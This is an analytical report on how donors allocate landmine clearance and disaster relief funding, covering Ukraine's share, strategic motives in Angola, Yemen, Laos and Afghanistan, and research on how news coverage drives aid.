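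Burkina Faso is the worst case of underfunding relative to casualties. Armed groups there began using pressure-plate mines in 2018, after the authorities started jamming the radio signals that set off roadside bombs. Improvised bombs and mines have since killed or injured more than 1,600 people. International donors gave the country $100,000 for mine action in 2024. Fighting limits what deminers can do, as in Myanmar, but risk education and care for survivors could use far more money.

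Other countries ask for small amounts to finish clearing their mines and do not get them. Guinea-Bissau, which found new minefields after declaring itself clear, has nine confirmed mined areas totalling 1.05 square kilometres, 15 newly suspected areas totalling 0.19 square kilometres, and 38 more of unknown size. In 2024 it asked for $7.6 million over three years. No other government has given it any mine action money since at least 2020, and its own government provided about $40,000 in 2024.

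Niger has one old minefield of 0.18 square kilometres beside a military post at Madama, in the Sahara. Its size has not changed since 2020. Niger wants $2.37 million from abroad over five years and would add $100,000 a year itself. It received nothing in 2024.

Niger's request is weak when judged by harm prevented, because it works out at about $13 of foreign money per square metre to clear desert that few civilians are likely to cross. In the same year, improvised mines in other parts of Niger killed or injured at least 48 people. The donors who turned down the Madama project may have been right, though the treaty's duty to clear every minefield is the main argument for funding it. But they did not offer Niger money for the more dangerous mines either. With 48 casualties and no mine action funding, Niger would almost certainly gain more from its first $100,000 than Ukraine would from another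 $100,000.

Guinea-Bissau's case is stronger on both grounds, since its minefields are in inhabited provinces and much of the work is survey, which is cheap. Peru's case is in between. It has 46 areas left to clear, totalling 0.28 square kilometres, and asked the other treaty members for five more years. Its government says it could finish in three with foreign help, but Peru received none in 2024 and has moved some of its own clearance money to other priorities.

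Mauritania has kept its mine action programme going on little, irregular funding. It received $2.5 million over five years, with nothing in 2020 or 2021, and France was its only donor in 2024. Mauritania says it has fallen behind because it lacks money. An operator that goes two years without money may lose its trained staff and have to train new ones.

The affected government is sometimes partly responsible for a lack of funding. Eritrea last reported the extent of its contamination in 2014, at 33 square kilometres, and has let one deadline pass before asking for an extension. Donors cannot know what a grant there would achieve. Niger and Guinea-Bissau, by contrast, have told the other treaty members how much land is left to clear and what clearing it would cost.

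### Whether Ukraine's money came from other countries

Ukraine received $62.9 million for mine action in 2015–2019 and $758.5 million in 2020–2024, rising from the 11th-largest recipient to the largest. Over the same periods, funding fell by 58% for Afghanistan, 42% for Laos, 38% for Syria and 24% for Iraq, all of which had been among the largest recipients. Together they lost $677 million, close to the $696 million that Ukraine gained.

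The match is entirely or mostly a coincidence. Total international funding also grew by about $690 million between the two periods, so donors could have paid for Ukraine's whole increase with new money. They gave about $2.7 billion outside Ukraine in each period. Some of the losses also began before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Iraq's funding has been falling since 2021, and the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. Funding for some other countries rose along with Ukraine's. Yemen's total more than tripled, Sri Lanka's doubled, and Vietnam's and Cambodia's rose by 69% and 39%.

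Yearly figures are better than five-year totals here, because the second five-year period includes two years before the invasion. The comparison has to use international money only, because the totals for all spending include different numbers of national budgets. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2019* (2019), an earlier edition of the survey, puts all spending in 2018 at $699.5 million, including the budgets of eight affected states. The 2024 total includes the budgets of 27 states and territories, so most of the apparent growth in national spending could come from better reporting.

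| Year | All international money, US$ million | Ukraine | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021, yearly average | 554 | 19 | 535 |
| 2022 | 798 | 160 | 639 |
| 2023 | 798 | 308 | 490 |
| 2024 | 761 | 252 | 509 |

In the first year of the war, donors gave Ukraine about $140 million more than before and the rest of the world about $100 million more, so Ukraine's increase was clearly additional. In 2023, Ukraine gained about $148 million and the rest of the world lost the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. When Ukraine's funding fell by $56 million in 2024, funding elsewhere rose by only about a third of that amount.

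The amount other countries lost to Ukraine depends on what donors would have given them without the war. If donors had kept giving the rest of the world $535 million a year, other countries lost about $36 million a year in 2023 and 2024, or a seventh of Ukraine's gain. If donors had instead raised their budgets with inflation, they would have given about $625 million a year, because American consumer prices rose by about 17% between the two pairs of years. They gave $499 million, so the shortfall was about half of Ukraine's gain, and using 2022 as the baseline gives a similar answer. The lower estimate is probably closer to the truth, because donors had not raised their budgets with prices in earlier years either. At least half of Ukraine's gain, and perhaps six-sevenths, was therefore money that demining in other countries would not have received.

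If a parliament votes money for Ukraine that it would not have voted for Afghanistan, Afghans are no worse off, and a ratio of $861,000 to $43,000 exaggerates the injustice. The total could still have prevented more harm if donors had divided it differently. But if a ministry stopped funding Ukraine, most of that money would probably leave mine action altogether.

Individual donors also vary in how much of their funding goes to Ukraine. Denmark more than doubled its mine action spending in 2024 and sent 76% of it to Ukraine, which left $4.7 million for everywhere else. Germany increased its spending by a quarter, gave Ukraine 23% of its total, and greatly increased its grants to Lebanon, Syria and Iraq.

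A recent fall in mine clearance is a further but less certain sign of harm elsewhere. Treaty members cleared 40% less land in 2024 than in 2023 and destroyed 105,640 anti-personnel mines, down from 160,566. Arab News reports that the survey's researchers partly blame reduced donor funding, but international funding fell by only 5%. A shift of money towards a country where deminers cannot work on the front line could explain some of the remaining decline. Insecurity and difficult ground, which the governments cite, could also have contributed, and the researchers have asked the governments for a fuller explanation.

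Cambodian deminers are among those who say that wars elsewhere have drawn away their funding, and in ABC News they describe donors moving money to Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan, Syria and Afghanistan. This does not match the figures up to 2024, when Cambodia's international funding was still rising and its own government's contribution fell. The complaint fits 2025 better, when the United States froze its foreign aid and, as UN News (2025) reports, mine action programmes closed in Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen, Colombia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe. Four of those six countries were among the ten that received the most money the year before.

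## Donors' foreign policy and commercial interests

The American freeze that closed those programmes in 2025 applied to foreign aid in general, regardless of which minefields were the most dangerous. In most donor countries, the ministry that pays for mine action also manages relations with the countries it helps, and has other aims in those relations.

Strategic interest is a donor's diplomatic, military or commercial reason for helping a particular recipient. Governments can use aid to reward allies or court new ones. Former colonial powers may favor places they once ruled, where they keep ties of language, business and migration. Donors may help nearby countries hit by war or disaster because refugees could cross their borders. Trade gives a donor reason to help a country that sells it oil, or to choose work that employs its own firms. A donor may also pay to remove bombs that its air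 force dropped, which clears the land and helps repair the donor's reputation.

A donor's selfish motive does not prove that funding was skewed, so each case below also needs an alternative explanation based on need, cost or access, and some idea of what evidence could distinguish the two.

### Development aid and disaster relief

The best-known statistical study is *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (2000), by the economists Alberto Alesina and David Dollar. They averaged the aid that rich governments gave to poorer countries between 1970 and 1994 over five-year periods, then used regressions to separate the influence of poverty, democracy, open trade, colonial history and alliances. They measured alliances by how often donor and recipient voted the same way in the UN General Assembly. Colonial history and UN voting mattered as much as poverty and good policy. A badly run former colony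 that was closed to trade but on good terms with its former colonizer received more aid than an equally poor, better-run country that had never been a colony.

The United States gave about a third of its aid to Egypt and Israel, France favoured its former colonies, and Japan favoured countries that voted with it. The Nordic countries gave more weight to poverty. The link between voting and aid could also run the other way, because a government may vote with a donor to keep its aid. The link with colonial history doesn't have that problem, since aid given after 1970 could not have caused earlier colonial ties.

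Fink and Redaelli studied emergency aid, which is closer to mine action because it is meant to protect people from immediate danger. Across 270 natural disasters, donors were significantly more generous to smaller countries, nearby countries, oil exporters and their own former colonies, though the size of these biases varied between donors.

Donors may favour neighbouring countries and those that share their language partly because of cost. Rescue teams from a neighbouring country arrive sooner and travel more cheaply, and a donor that shares a language with the recipient and already has staff there can spend money faster. A preference for oil exporters is harder to explain by cost. Oil exporters can often better afford their own relief than other countries hit by a similar storm, so allocating aid by need would usually favour the other countries.

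Fink and Redaelli found that donors favoured politically less aligned countries, the reverse of Alesina and Dollar's result on alliances. A flood may give a government an inexpensive way to improve relations with a country it quarrels with, while development aid, which runs for years, is better suited to rewarding friends. Both uses of aid would be strategic. But a donor that helps unfriendly countries may also be ignoring politics, as the principle of impartiality requires. Researchers can use a regression to distinguish these motives only if the donor gives unfriendly countries more than need would justify.

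Fink and Redaelli also found strong evidence that donors follow one another rather than deciding independently. If one government gives aid to a country because it exports oil, others with no interest in the oil could therefore give too, making the skew larger than the first government's grant.

### Angola

No comparable regression exists for mine action, and the most detailed study of donors' motives covers only Angola. In *Geopolitics and geoeconomics in funding humanitarian mine action*, Hegedűs (2022) examined the $159.9 million that 15 donors gave the country between 2010 and 2020. The United States supplied 41%, the European Commission 32% and Japan 9%. Hegedűs compared these sums with trade figures and the donors' policy documents, without a statistical test, and concluded that geopolitics and Angola's resource wealth both mattered.

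The argument about the United States rests mainly on who runs its demining programme and why. The State Department funds demining through an office in its Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, the department's link to the Pentagon, and one of the programme's two stated aims is to promote American foreign policy interests. The American companies Chevron and ExxonMobil together produced 45% of Angola's oil. Hegedűs also cites analysts who see Japan's aid to Africa as a way to secure fuel and counter China. Japan promotes its own demining technology through its grants.

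Several of Hegedűs's figures fit this poorly. China bought 56% of Angola's oil exports and the United States only 5%, yet China had not officially reported any money for mine action anywhere since 2008. The European Union, Angola's main source of imports, gave nothing for mine action there after 2017, although it increased its mine action spending worldwide by 35% between 2011–2015 and 2016–2020. Oil and gas companies, including BP and ENI, gave Angola $39.2 million for mine action in 2019, compared with $26.8 million from institutional donors. Donor ministries have less reason to fund mine clearance if companies will pay to make the land they need safe.

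The United States did not especially favour Angola either. Angola received 3.6% of what the United States spent on mine action and related weapons clearance between 1993 and 2020, and 2.8% of all donors' mine action money between 2010 and 2020. At a 2.8% share, it would have received about $1.2 million a year less from the United States. The periods don't match, so the comparison is rough, but oil seems to have brought Angola little extra funding. Angola reported 85 square kilometres of contaminated land in 2020, which may be enough to explain the grants.

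Donors' own accounts are a limited guide to their motives. In a 2010 study for the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, which Hegedűs cites, donors ranked their reasons for choosing a country. Commitment to the Mine Ban Treaty came first, need second and the donor's geographic strategy third. Few officials would tell a researcher that strategy came before need, so the ranking may understate the influence of strategy.

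Provincial spending records could show whether oil or need better explains American funding in Angola. The country's oil lies mostly offshore in the north-west, while the two provinces most contaminated by landmines, Cuando Cubango and Moxico, are in the south-east and east. Need would be the better explanation if the money went mainly to those two provinces, and commerce would be if it went to ports, roads and investment sites elsewhere.

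The choice of activity is also ambiguous evidence of donors' motives. No donor gave Angola money specifically for mine victims from 2012 to 2020, although the country has tens of thousands of them. A donor interested in investment would fund land clearance and not help for survivors. But donors everywhere spend little on survivors through mine action budgets, and some pay for their care through general health programmes.

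### Saudi money in Yemen

Saudi Arabia has a more direct interest in Yemen than any donor has in Angola. The two countries share a long border, and in 2015 Saudi Arabia began leading a military intervention there against the Houthis, the armed movement that holds the capital and most of the north. In 2024 Saudi Arabia supplied 84% of Yemen's mine action funding, about $39.6 million. That was almost nine-tenths of everything it gave for mine action that year, according to figures from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Saudi Arabia appears to be paying to clear land for the side it backs in the war.

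Limited access explains much of the same pattern. Mine Action Review, which assesses clearance programmes country by country, reports that the Houthis detained several UN staff and that Humanity & Inclusion, the only international demining organisation working in the north, stopped its operations there. The United States has also designated the Houthis a terrorist organisation, which adds legal risk for any charity that deals with them. Even a strictly impartial donor would now have to spend most of its Yemen budget outside Houthi-controlled areas. Work in those areas is also risky, and in October 2026 a Houthi siege trapped about 30 HALO staff in the city of Taiz.

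Both explanations predict clearance outside Houthi areas, so the useful evidence is which sites were cleared there. Task lists would show whether Saudi-funded teams cleared the paths and fields where civilians were being hurt, or military roads and border land. A truce that opened the north to clearance teams would provide another test.

How far Saudi Arabia's $39.6 million for Yemen skewed funding depends mainly on where the money would otherwise have gone. It probably would not have gone to Myanmar, since Saudi Arabia recorded no mine action contributions in 2020 or 2021 and gives little outside Yemen. Yemen's high place in the country rankings is almost entirely due to its neighbour's contribution. Without it, Yemen would have received about $7.5 million, or $46,000 per recorded casualty, close to Afghanistan's $43,000.

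Nearness alone doesn't lead donors to make such grants. Poland borders Ukraine but gave less than $1 million to mine action worldwide in 2024, while Denmark, which does not, gave Ukraine $14.4 million.

### France and Mauritania

France ruled Mauritania until 1960 and was its only mine action donor in 2024. France gave $18 million for mine action that year, but among its other former colonies in the region, Niger received nothing from any donor, and Burkina Faso and Chad received very little. This weakens the case that colonial ties explain France's support for Mauritania.

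Alliance with France might explain the difference, since military governments in Niger and Burkina Faso expelled French troops in 2023, while Mauritania stayed on good terms with Paris. Chad doesn't fit, because French soldiers were still based there throughout 2024, though with only four countries, almost any explanation will have an exception.

Portugal is a clearer counterexample. It ruled Angola and Guinea-Bissau until the 1970s, and both still have minefields. Portugal gave nothing for mine action in 2023 and less than $1 million worldwide in 2024.

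France's position as sole donor also raises the question of why other donors are absent. Ignorance of the cost is an unlikely reason, since Norway's foreign ministry paid for the pilot study behind Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Getting to Completion*, a brief on clearance budgets in Lebanon, Mauritania and Zimbabwe. Mauritania's remaining mines may hurt too few people to attract donors who follow need. If so, France's small grants look more like a favour that does little harm than a serious distortion. Casualty and land-use records for the remaining minefields would settle this better than evidence about French motives.

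### Laos and the duty to repair

The United States supplied 72% of Laos's mine action money in 2024, about $23.5 million. American aircraft bombed the country during the Vietnam War, and ABC News calls it the most heavily bombed country per capita in history. Charles Ray, a veteran of that war and later ambassador to Cambodia, told the Associated Press that paying for demining showed that the United States could help nations rebuild as well as break things. He was describing both an obligation and a diplomatic benefit. Laos also borders China, which competes with Washington for influence in the region.

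Need is a strong alternative explanation, since the bombs are still killing people and the country that dropped them would be a natural donor even if it gained nothing. Timing can help separate the motives. Grants made out of a duty to repair should stay fairly steady until the bombs are gone, while grants driven by rivalry should rise and fall with diplomacy. Laos received 42% less from all donors in 2020–2024 than in the previous five years, though the number of bombs had not fallen by that much. This is evidence against steady funding for repair, but it doesn't show which donors cut their grants or why.

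Repairing past harm can be a good reason for a donor to pay, but it can be a poor way to divide money between countries because it favors people whose land was contaminated by a rich state that accepts responsibility. Armed groups laid the mines in Burkina Faso, and the army and militias laid those in Myanmar. None of them is likely to pay to remove them. Angola is an intermediate case because, as Hegedűs points out, the United States backed the rebel movement UNITA, which laid some of the mines that American money now removes.

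### Afghanistan under the Taliban

Afghanistan is the clearest case of politics overriding need, although the timing does not fit well with the simplest explanation, that donors cut funding in response to the Taliban takeover. Its mine action funding fell by 60% between 2022 and 2023, well after the Taliban took Kabul. In 2023, mine action funding for Ukraine rose by as much as funding for the rest of the world fell.

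Competition from Ukraine cannot explain all of the fall in Afghanistan's funding. Funding outside Ukraine shrank by 23% that year. A proportional cut would have reduced Afghanistan's funding from roughly $67 million to about $52 million, but it fell to $27 million, so something specific to Afghanistan accounts for about $25 million of the loss. The Taliban's December 2022 ban on Afghan women working for charities may have contributed by making it harder to teach women and girls about explosives, though it obstructed clearance much less.

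Donors' records could show whether the remaining cut was political. If governments that gave Ukraine nothing extra also cut funding for Afghanistan, Ukraine was not the reason for their cuts. If they moved the money to other Afghan programmes that the Taliban could not influence, they were probably trying to bypass the government while still helping Afghans. Donors had a way to do this in 2024, when a UN-managed trust fund for Afghanistan contributed to mine action.

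Myanmar, Syria and Afghanistan had most of the world's mine casualties in 2024 but received little of the demining money, and the largest Western donors shunned all three governments that year. Fighting restricted work in Myanmar and parts of Syria, but Afghanistan was mostly open to deminers. After natural disasters, by contrast, Fink and Redaelli found that donors were more generous to less aligned countries. Demining takes years and requires regular dealings with a national authority, which may make it politically harder for donors than sending tents.

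Withholding mine action grants puts little pressure on the Taliban, because most of them go to international charities. Afghan children suffer most of the harm. They made up 77% of the country's casualties in 2024, according to UN News' *UN sounds alarm as landmine deaths rise amid funding cuts* (2025), and OCHA put their share at 78% in October 2026.

### American equipment for Ukraine

In late October 2026 the United States gave $7.9 million of demining equipment to Ukraine's State Special Transport Service, a military engineering body. The US Embassy stated a commercial motive more plainly than donors usually do, saying that demining helps protect American security and economic interests because it lets American companies work safely in Ukraine (quoted in Ukrainian in Чиренко, 2026, *Українські сапери отримали від США обладнання майже на $8 млн*).

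The companies have specific prospects. Earlier that month, the US–Ukraine Reconstruction Investment Fund announced its first critical minerals deal (Basmat, 2026, *US-Ukrainian fund unveils first critical minerals deal*). Demining is also a business in itself. Ukraine's defence ministry held a meeting at which it sought to involve American firms with mine action experience in Asia and Africa (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ivan Sopiha*).

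But the embassy had made a similar gift to the same service in July 2024, under a different president, and explained it differently. In its announcement, reproduced in CISR's *U.S. Donates $5.8M for Ukraine Demining Operations* (2024), it described the danger to civilians and the damage to economic recovery. Шульга's *США передали Україні обладнання для розмінування майже на 8 млн доларів* still introduces the 2026 delivery with the threat to civilians and to the country's recovery. The recipient and the kind of aid stayed the same while the emphasis changed, so the 2026 statement is better evidence of how officials now justify the aid than of why Ukraine receives it.

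American officials have mentioned national interest for much longer. A State Department page archived in 2004, *U.S. Humanitarian Mine Action Program*, described relieving suffering "while promoting U.S. interests". A later edition of the department's annual report, *To Walk the Earth in Safety*, linked its weapons clearance to countries "central to U.S. security interests". However, the programme was active in 58 countries in 2019, and not all of them can have been central to those interests.

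The embassy says that American-trained units of the transport service have returned 1,764 square kilometres to safe use and destroyed or disabled more than 262,000 mines and other explosive items. That is more land than all treaty members together released in 2024, though the Ukrainian figure covers several years. A commercial motive could still distort the work inside Ukraine if teams cleared mineral sites before the villages where people were being hurt. Comparing the places where teams used the new equipment with casualty records would show whether that happened.

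### Whether self-interest enlarges the total

Officials who appeal to national interest can reply that an impartial budget would be smaller, as can those who appeal to voters' preferences.

In the earlier example of countries A and B, an impartial donor can avert 10 casualties with $10 million. The table shows how much a self-interested donor would need to avert the same number.

| Self-interested donor's split between A and B | Casualties averted with $10 million | Budget needed to avert 10, $ million |
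|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters to A | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| Half to each | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| One-tenth to A | 6 | 27.8 |
| Everything to B | 3.2 | 100 |

A small increase in the total budget can offset mild skew, but offsetting severe skew takes a very large one. A minister who claims that favouring B doubles the budget can make a good case for an even split, but not for giving B nine-tenths of the money.

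Some evidence suggests that motives other than treaty duty produce a lot of mine action money. Six states outside the Mine Ban Treaty, including the United States and Saudi Arabia, gave $256 million in 2024, a third of the international total. Their contributions raised the total by half, from $505 million. In the example, an increase of that size would more than make up for an even split, but not for giving B nine-tenths. However, some of the $256 million was surely generosity, which these states might have given without any strategic reason.

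The defence fails when strategic giving also diverts money from elsewhere. Both results occurred among three European donors that increased their budgets after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

| Donor | All mine action money, yearly average 2020–2021, US$ million | All mine action money, 2024 | To Ukraine, 2024 | Everywhere else, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 59.6 | 100.4 | 22.8 | 77.6 |
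| Netherlands | 17.1 | 43.6 | 15.2 | 28.4 |
| Denmark | 14.3 | 19.1 | 14.4 | 4.7 |

Germany and the Netherlands gave more for mine action in countries other than Ukraine in 2024 than they had given to all countries, Ukraine included, before the invasion. The Dutch figure may include a little money for Ukraine, because one programme covers both Ukraine and other countries, but not enough to change the result. Denmark's total also rose by a third, but its funding for other countries fell to a third of its former budget. The true fall was perhaps smaller, because some of the earlier budget may have gone to Ukraine. Even if the war persuaded Danish politicians to spend more on mine action, part of Ukraine's share still came from money that had gone to other countries.

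Donors' strategic interests may increase total aid. Development aid fell for several years in the 1990s, after the end of the Cold War removed one reason for giving it. But many donors were also cutting their deficits then, and the smaller aid budgets may have been better allocated. Strategic interests can also reduce total aid. The Associated Press reports that today's wars are raising defence spending and leaving less for aid.

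Two decades of appeals to American interests did not protect mine action from the 2025 freeze either. Support for Cambodia has since restarted, and equipment is reaching Ukraine. An official who has to justify each grant by its benefit to American companies can make a case for a country with a minerals deal, but would struggle to make one for Burkina Faso.

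## News coverage and public attention

Public attention can also steer aid, even when the donor government has nothing to gain. Journalists report a disaster, viewers and charities call for help, members of parliament ask what the government is doing, and the minister announces a grant. This skews the allocation when editors don't give the most space to the crises where money could prevent the most harm. A grave crisis may get little coverage because reporters cannot reach it, it develops slowly, or something else fills the news that week.

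In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) describe four ways a news story could change a government's decision. Viewers who learn of a disaster may lobby for help. Politicians may act because they expect good publicity. Officials may take the coverage as a sign that voters care, and the coverage may itself make voters care more. Eisensee and Strömberg measured the combined effect but could not separate the four effects.

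### Why coverage and aid rise together

Crises that get more coverage usually get more aid, but this does not show that the coverage caused the aid. An earthquake that kills 50,000 people would attract both reporters and relief teams even if neither influenced the other. Researchers can adjust for the number of deaths, but not for everything that makes a disaster severe. Wars in which donors have a strategic interest also attract both coverage and aid.

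Politicians can also lead journalists to a story. Jonathan Mermin, whom Eisensee and Strömberg quote, found that influential politicians had spoken out about Somalia before the television networks decided to cover it. The American intervention there in 1992 is nonetheless one of the most cited cases of television driving foreign policy.

In *The Politics of Humanitarian Aid* (2005), Drury, Olson and Van Belle examined American aid after about 1,900 disasters abroad between 1964 and 1995. They concluded that foreign policy and domestic politics influenced aid more than anything else, especially the decision whether to help at all. Each additional New York Times story about a disaster was associated with about half a million dollars more in aid, a result cited by Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright in *How news coverage influences countries' emergency aid budgets* (City St George's, 2021).

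Drury and colleagues treated coverage as a measure of how much a disaster mattered to Americans. On that reading, public concern produced both the stories and the money, so running one more story would not have added half a million dollars.

Case comparisons show that the causes are hard to separate. In *Forgotten Humanitarian Crises*, Olsen, Carstensen and colleagues (2002) counted articles in 23 American and European newspapers and compared the counts with aid and rough estimates of need. The last column of the table shows aid per person.

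| Crisis | Articles in three months | Aid, US$ million | People affected or needing food aid, million | Aid per person, US$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone in India, 1999 | 91 | 23 | 12.6 | 2 |
| Floods in Mozambique, 2000 | 382 | 166 | 1.5 | 111 |
| Kosovo, 1999 (aid is for the whole Balkans) | 4,983 | 1,168 | 1.5 | 779 |
| Sudan, 1999 | 164 | 213 | 2.4 | 89 |
| Angola, 1999 | 277 | 150 | 1–1.8 | 83–150 |
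| North Korea, 1999 | 320 | 236 | 4–7 | 34–59 |

The cyclone in the Indian state of Orissa and the floods in Mozambique best fit the explanation that media coverage drives aid. The cyclone killed nearly 10,000 people and the floods about 800, but Mozambique received about 60 times as much aid per person affected. Indian authorities kept reporters out of the worst areas for the first four or five days. In Mozambique, the South African air force flew reporters in, and they filmed helicopters rescuing people from treetops, including a woman who had just given birth in a tree. Neither disaster affected donors' security. Some of the gap in aid still reflects need, because India ran its own relief effort while Mozambique depended almost entirely on outsiders.

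Kosovo is weak evidence about media influence because Western governments had gone to war over it. Angola and North Korea are evidence against a strong media effect. Olsen and colleagues counted four items about Angola on Danish television in the first quarters of 1998, 1999 and 2000 combined, yet Angola received at least $100 million in aid every year from 1997 to 2001. They attribute Angola's aid to the UN agencies and charities that had worked there for a decade and lobbied donors directly, and North Korea's to fears that hunger would destabilise a hostile, heavily armed state.

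In Afghanistan, aid and news coverage both rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 increased Washington's interest in the country, although the need for food had not changed. About six million Afghans needed food aid shortly before the attacks, and about six million still did in August 2002. Donors gave $232 million in the first nine months of 2001 and $433 million in the last three. The newspapers printed 837 articles about the country in the first quarter of 2001 and 6,684 in the first quarter of 2002.

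Olsen and colleagues conclude that the media are only occasionally decisive, mainly where donors have no security interest. In a shorter version, published in Forced Migration Review as *Humanitarian crises*, they write that only Mozambique supports the common belief that coverage is crucial. The comparison shows that a crisis can receive substantial aid without coverage, but it cannot show how often coverage matters because the researchers chose the cases to illustrate rival explanations.

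### Disasters during the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, whose victims received no American relief. A year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

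Eisensee and Strömberg used competing news to separate the effect of a disaster's coverage from the effect of its severity. The Olympics or a celebrity trial in Los Angeles can reduce coverage of a flood in Bangladesh, but neither affects how severe the flood is.

Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance (OFDA) helped in 19% of them. The researchers then searched an archive of the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC and, from 1995, CNN. They counted a disaster as covered if a story that aired between two days before the event and 40 days after it named both the country and the type of disaster. The networks covered 12% of the disasters.

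Eisensee and Strömberg measured competing news in two ways. The first was whether the Olympics took place in the days after the disaster, when the networks would normally have covered it. The second, which they call news pressure, was the time the networks gave to their top three news segments, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, those segments averaged 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour broadcast. To avoid confusing news pressure with seasons, long-term trends or lasting differences between countries, they adjusted for the year, month, country and type of disaster. They also checked that disasters in busy news periods were no more or less deadly than others.

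When the top three news segments ran 2.4 minutes longer, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by about 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by about 3. A disaster during the Olympics was 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 percentage points less likely to receive relief.

The effect of coverage can be estimated by dividing the lost relief by the lost coverage. Of every 1,000 disasters that strike in busy news periods, about 40 lose their coverage and about 30 lose their relief. If the other news affects relief only by displacing coverage, coverage would have brought relief to about three-quarters of those 40. The same calculation for the Olympics gives slightly more than 100%, which is impossible and reflects the wide margin of error.

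Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by 68 percentage points, using both measures together and adjusting for the numbers killed and affected. The standard error is about 25 points, so the true effect could plausibly be as low as 18 points.

This large effect applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news in a quiet week but not in a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have received relief whatever else was on television, and many small landslides would have received none. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that the average effect across all disasters is no more than about 16 percentage points. That is the difference in relief rates between covered and uncovered disasters of similar recorded severity. It probably overstates the effect because the covered disasters were also worse in ways that nobody recorded. If the 16 points also held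 for the roughly 625 disasters that made the news, coverage would explain about 100 of roughly 990 decisions to send relief. The number could be higher if many of those disasters were borderline.

Eisensee and Strömberg calculate that a disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving relief. A disaster in the busiest news period had to kill about six times as many as one in the quietest.

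A big news event might also reduce relief by distracting officials directly, rather than by reducing television coverage of disasters. To test this, Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the third of disasters in each year that fell in the busiest news periods. The remaining disasters fell in ordinary or slow news periods, and the difference between those is unlikely to change how much attention officials pay to a distant flood. The estimated effect of coverage stayed about the same, although it became much less precise. The Olympic effect on relief also did not shrink when they left out the summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which had caused political disputes. World Series baseball games had an effect of similar size, but it was not statistically significant.

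Newspapers may have dropped disaster stories when the networks did, in which case newspaper coverage accounts for some of the measured effect. This would weaken the claim that television alone was responsible, but not the case that coverage matters.

The study's outcome is a yes or no, not an amount of money. An ambassador's declaration initially released at most $25,000, raised to $50,000 in 2002. But some American food aid also required a declaration, and in 2002 other American agencies spent four dollars on a disaster for each dollar from OFDA. The results do not show where the money went when a disaster did not receive it. If OFDA spent it on a worse disaster later in the year, the first disaster's loss of coverage may even have improved the allocation.

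The networks were about 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days, so coverage of one disaster did not seem to displace coverage of another. This is evidence against the idea that audiences tire of disasters, at least over a few days.

### Which disasters make the news

Some kinds of disaster get little coverage no matter when they happen. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated how many people each kind would have to kill to be as likely to get network coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one person, if both happened in the same country and affected the same number of people.

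| Disaster | Share that the networks covered | Deaths needed to match one volcano death | Share that received American relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

The well-known ratio for food shortages is uncertain because it comes from only 38 events, and shifting the underlying estimate by one standard error would reduce it to about 7,500. The order of the list is more reliable than the numbers. By the same method, a disaster in Africa had to kill 45 times as many people as one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage, and one in the Pacific 91 times as many.

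Droughts received relief more often than volcanoes did, even though the networks almost never covered them. Droughts killed far more people on average, and slow disasters give officials time to learn about them from embassies and aid agencies. The lack of coverage probably still deprived drought victims of some relief, as Eisensee and Strömberg argue.

Journalists still favor some types of disaster over others, as they did in the era of evening television. *Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) used 135 million articles published since 2016 to track how 466 news sources in 123 countries covered disasters abroad. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received much more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Coverage also rose with the number of deaths, so journalists respond to severity as well as spectacle. The study measured attention and not aid, so it does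 not show that news coverage still influences as much funding.

### How officials respond to coverage

Scott, Bunce and Wright interviewed 30 senior officials responsible for humanitarian aid in 16 democracies. Those countries supplied over 90% of the world's humanitarian funding in 2020, according to City, University of London's *16-country study shows how news shapes governments' humanitarian aid* (2021).

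The officials said that sudden, intense coverage sometimes increased aid whether or not the crisis merited it. One described a contribution after the 2020 Beirut port explosion. The budget was very limited, and "as a middle-income country, Lebanon would not have featured on it", but the government gave early because of media interest. Others cited the Nepal earthquake and the Rohingya refugee crisis, both in 2015, as examples.

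Coverage reached officials through the public, charities and above all elected politicians, who wanted to be able to say what the government had done. Officials rarely described being moved by the pictures themselves. National newspapers and broadcasters mattered more than CNN, the BBC or social media, because ministers depend on voters at home. Sudden waves of stories also had more influence, because they left officials little time to prepare a defence of giving nothing.

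This pressure affected only the emergency reserve, a fairly small sum that governments keep for sudden or fast-worsening crises. The officials said that coverage did not change the much larger annual allocations, which go mainly to long-running crises. They had months to prepare these allocations, and when ministers worried about publicity, the officials explained the allocation instead of changing it.

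A minister who announces additional money for a disaster may add nothing to total aid. If the grant comes from a fixed reserve, less is left for the next emergency. The loss is almost invisible because nobody yet knows what that emergency will be. Total aid would rise only if the finance ministry topped up the reserve. The interviews show that governments respond to the news, but they do not measure how often reserves run short as a result.

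Officials have promised to fund according to need, so they have a reason to say that publicity does not affect their main budget. Their account is still consistent with Eisensee and Strömberg's results, which also concern quick decisions about sudden disasters.

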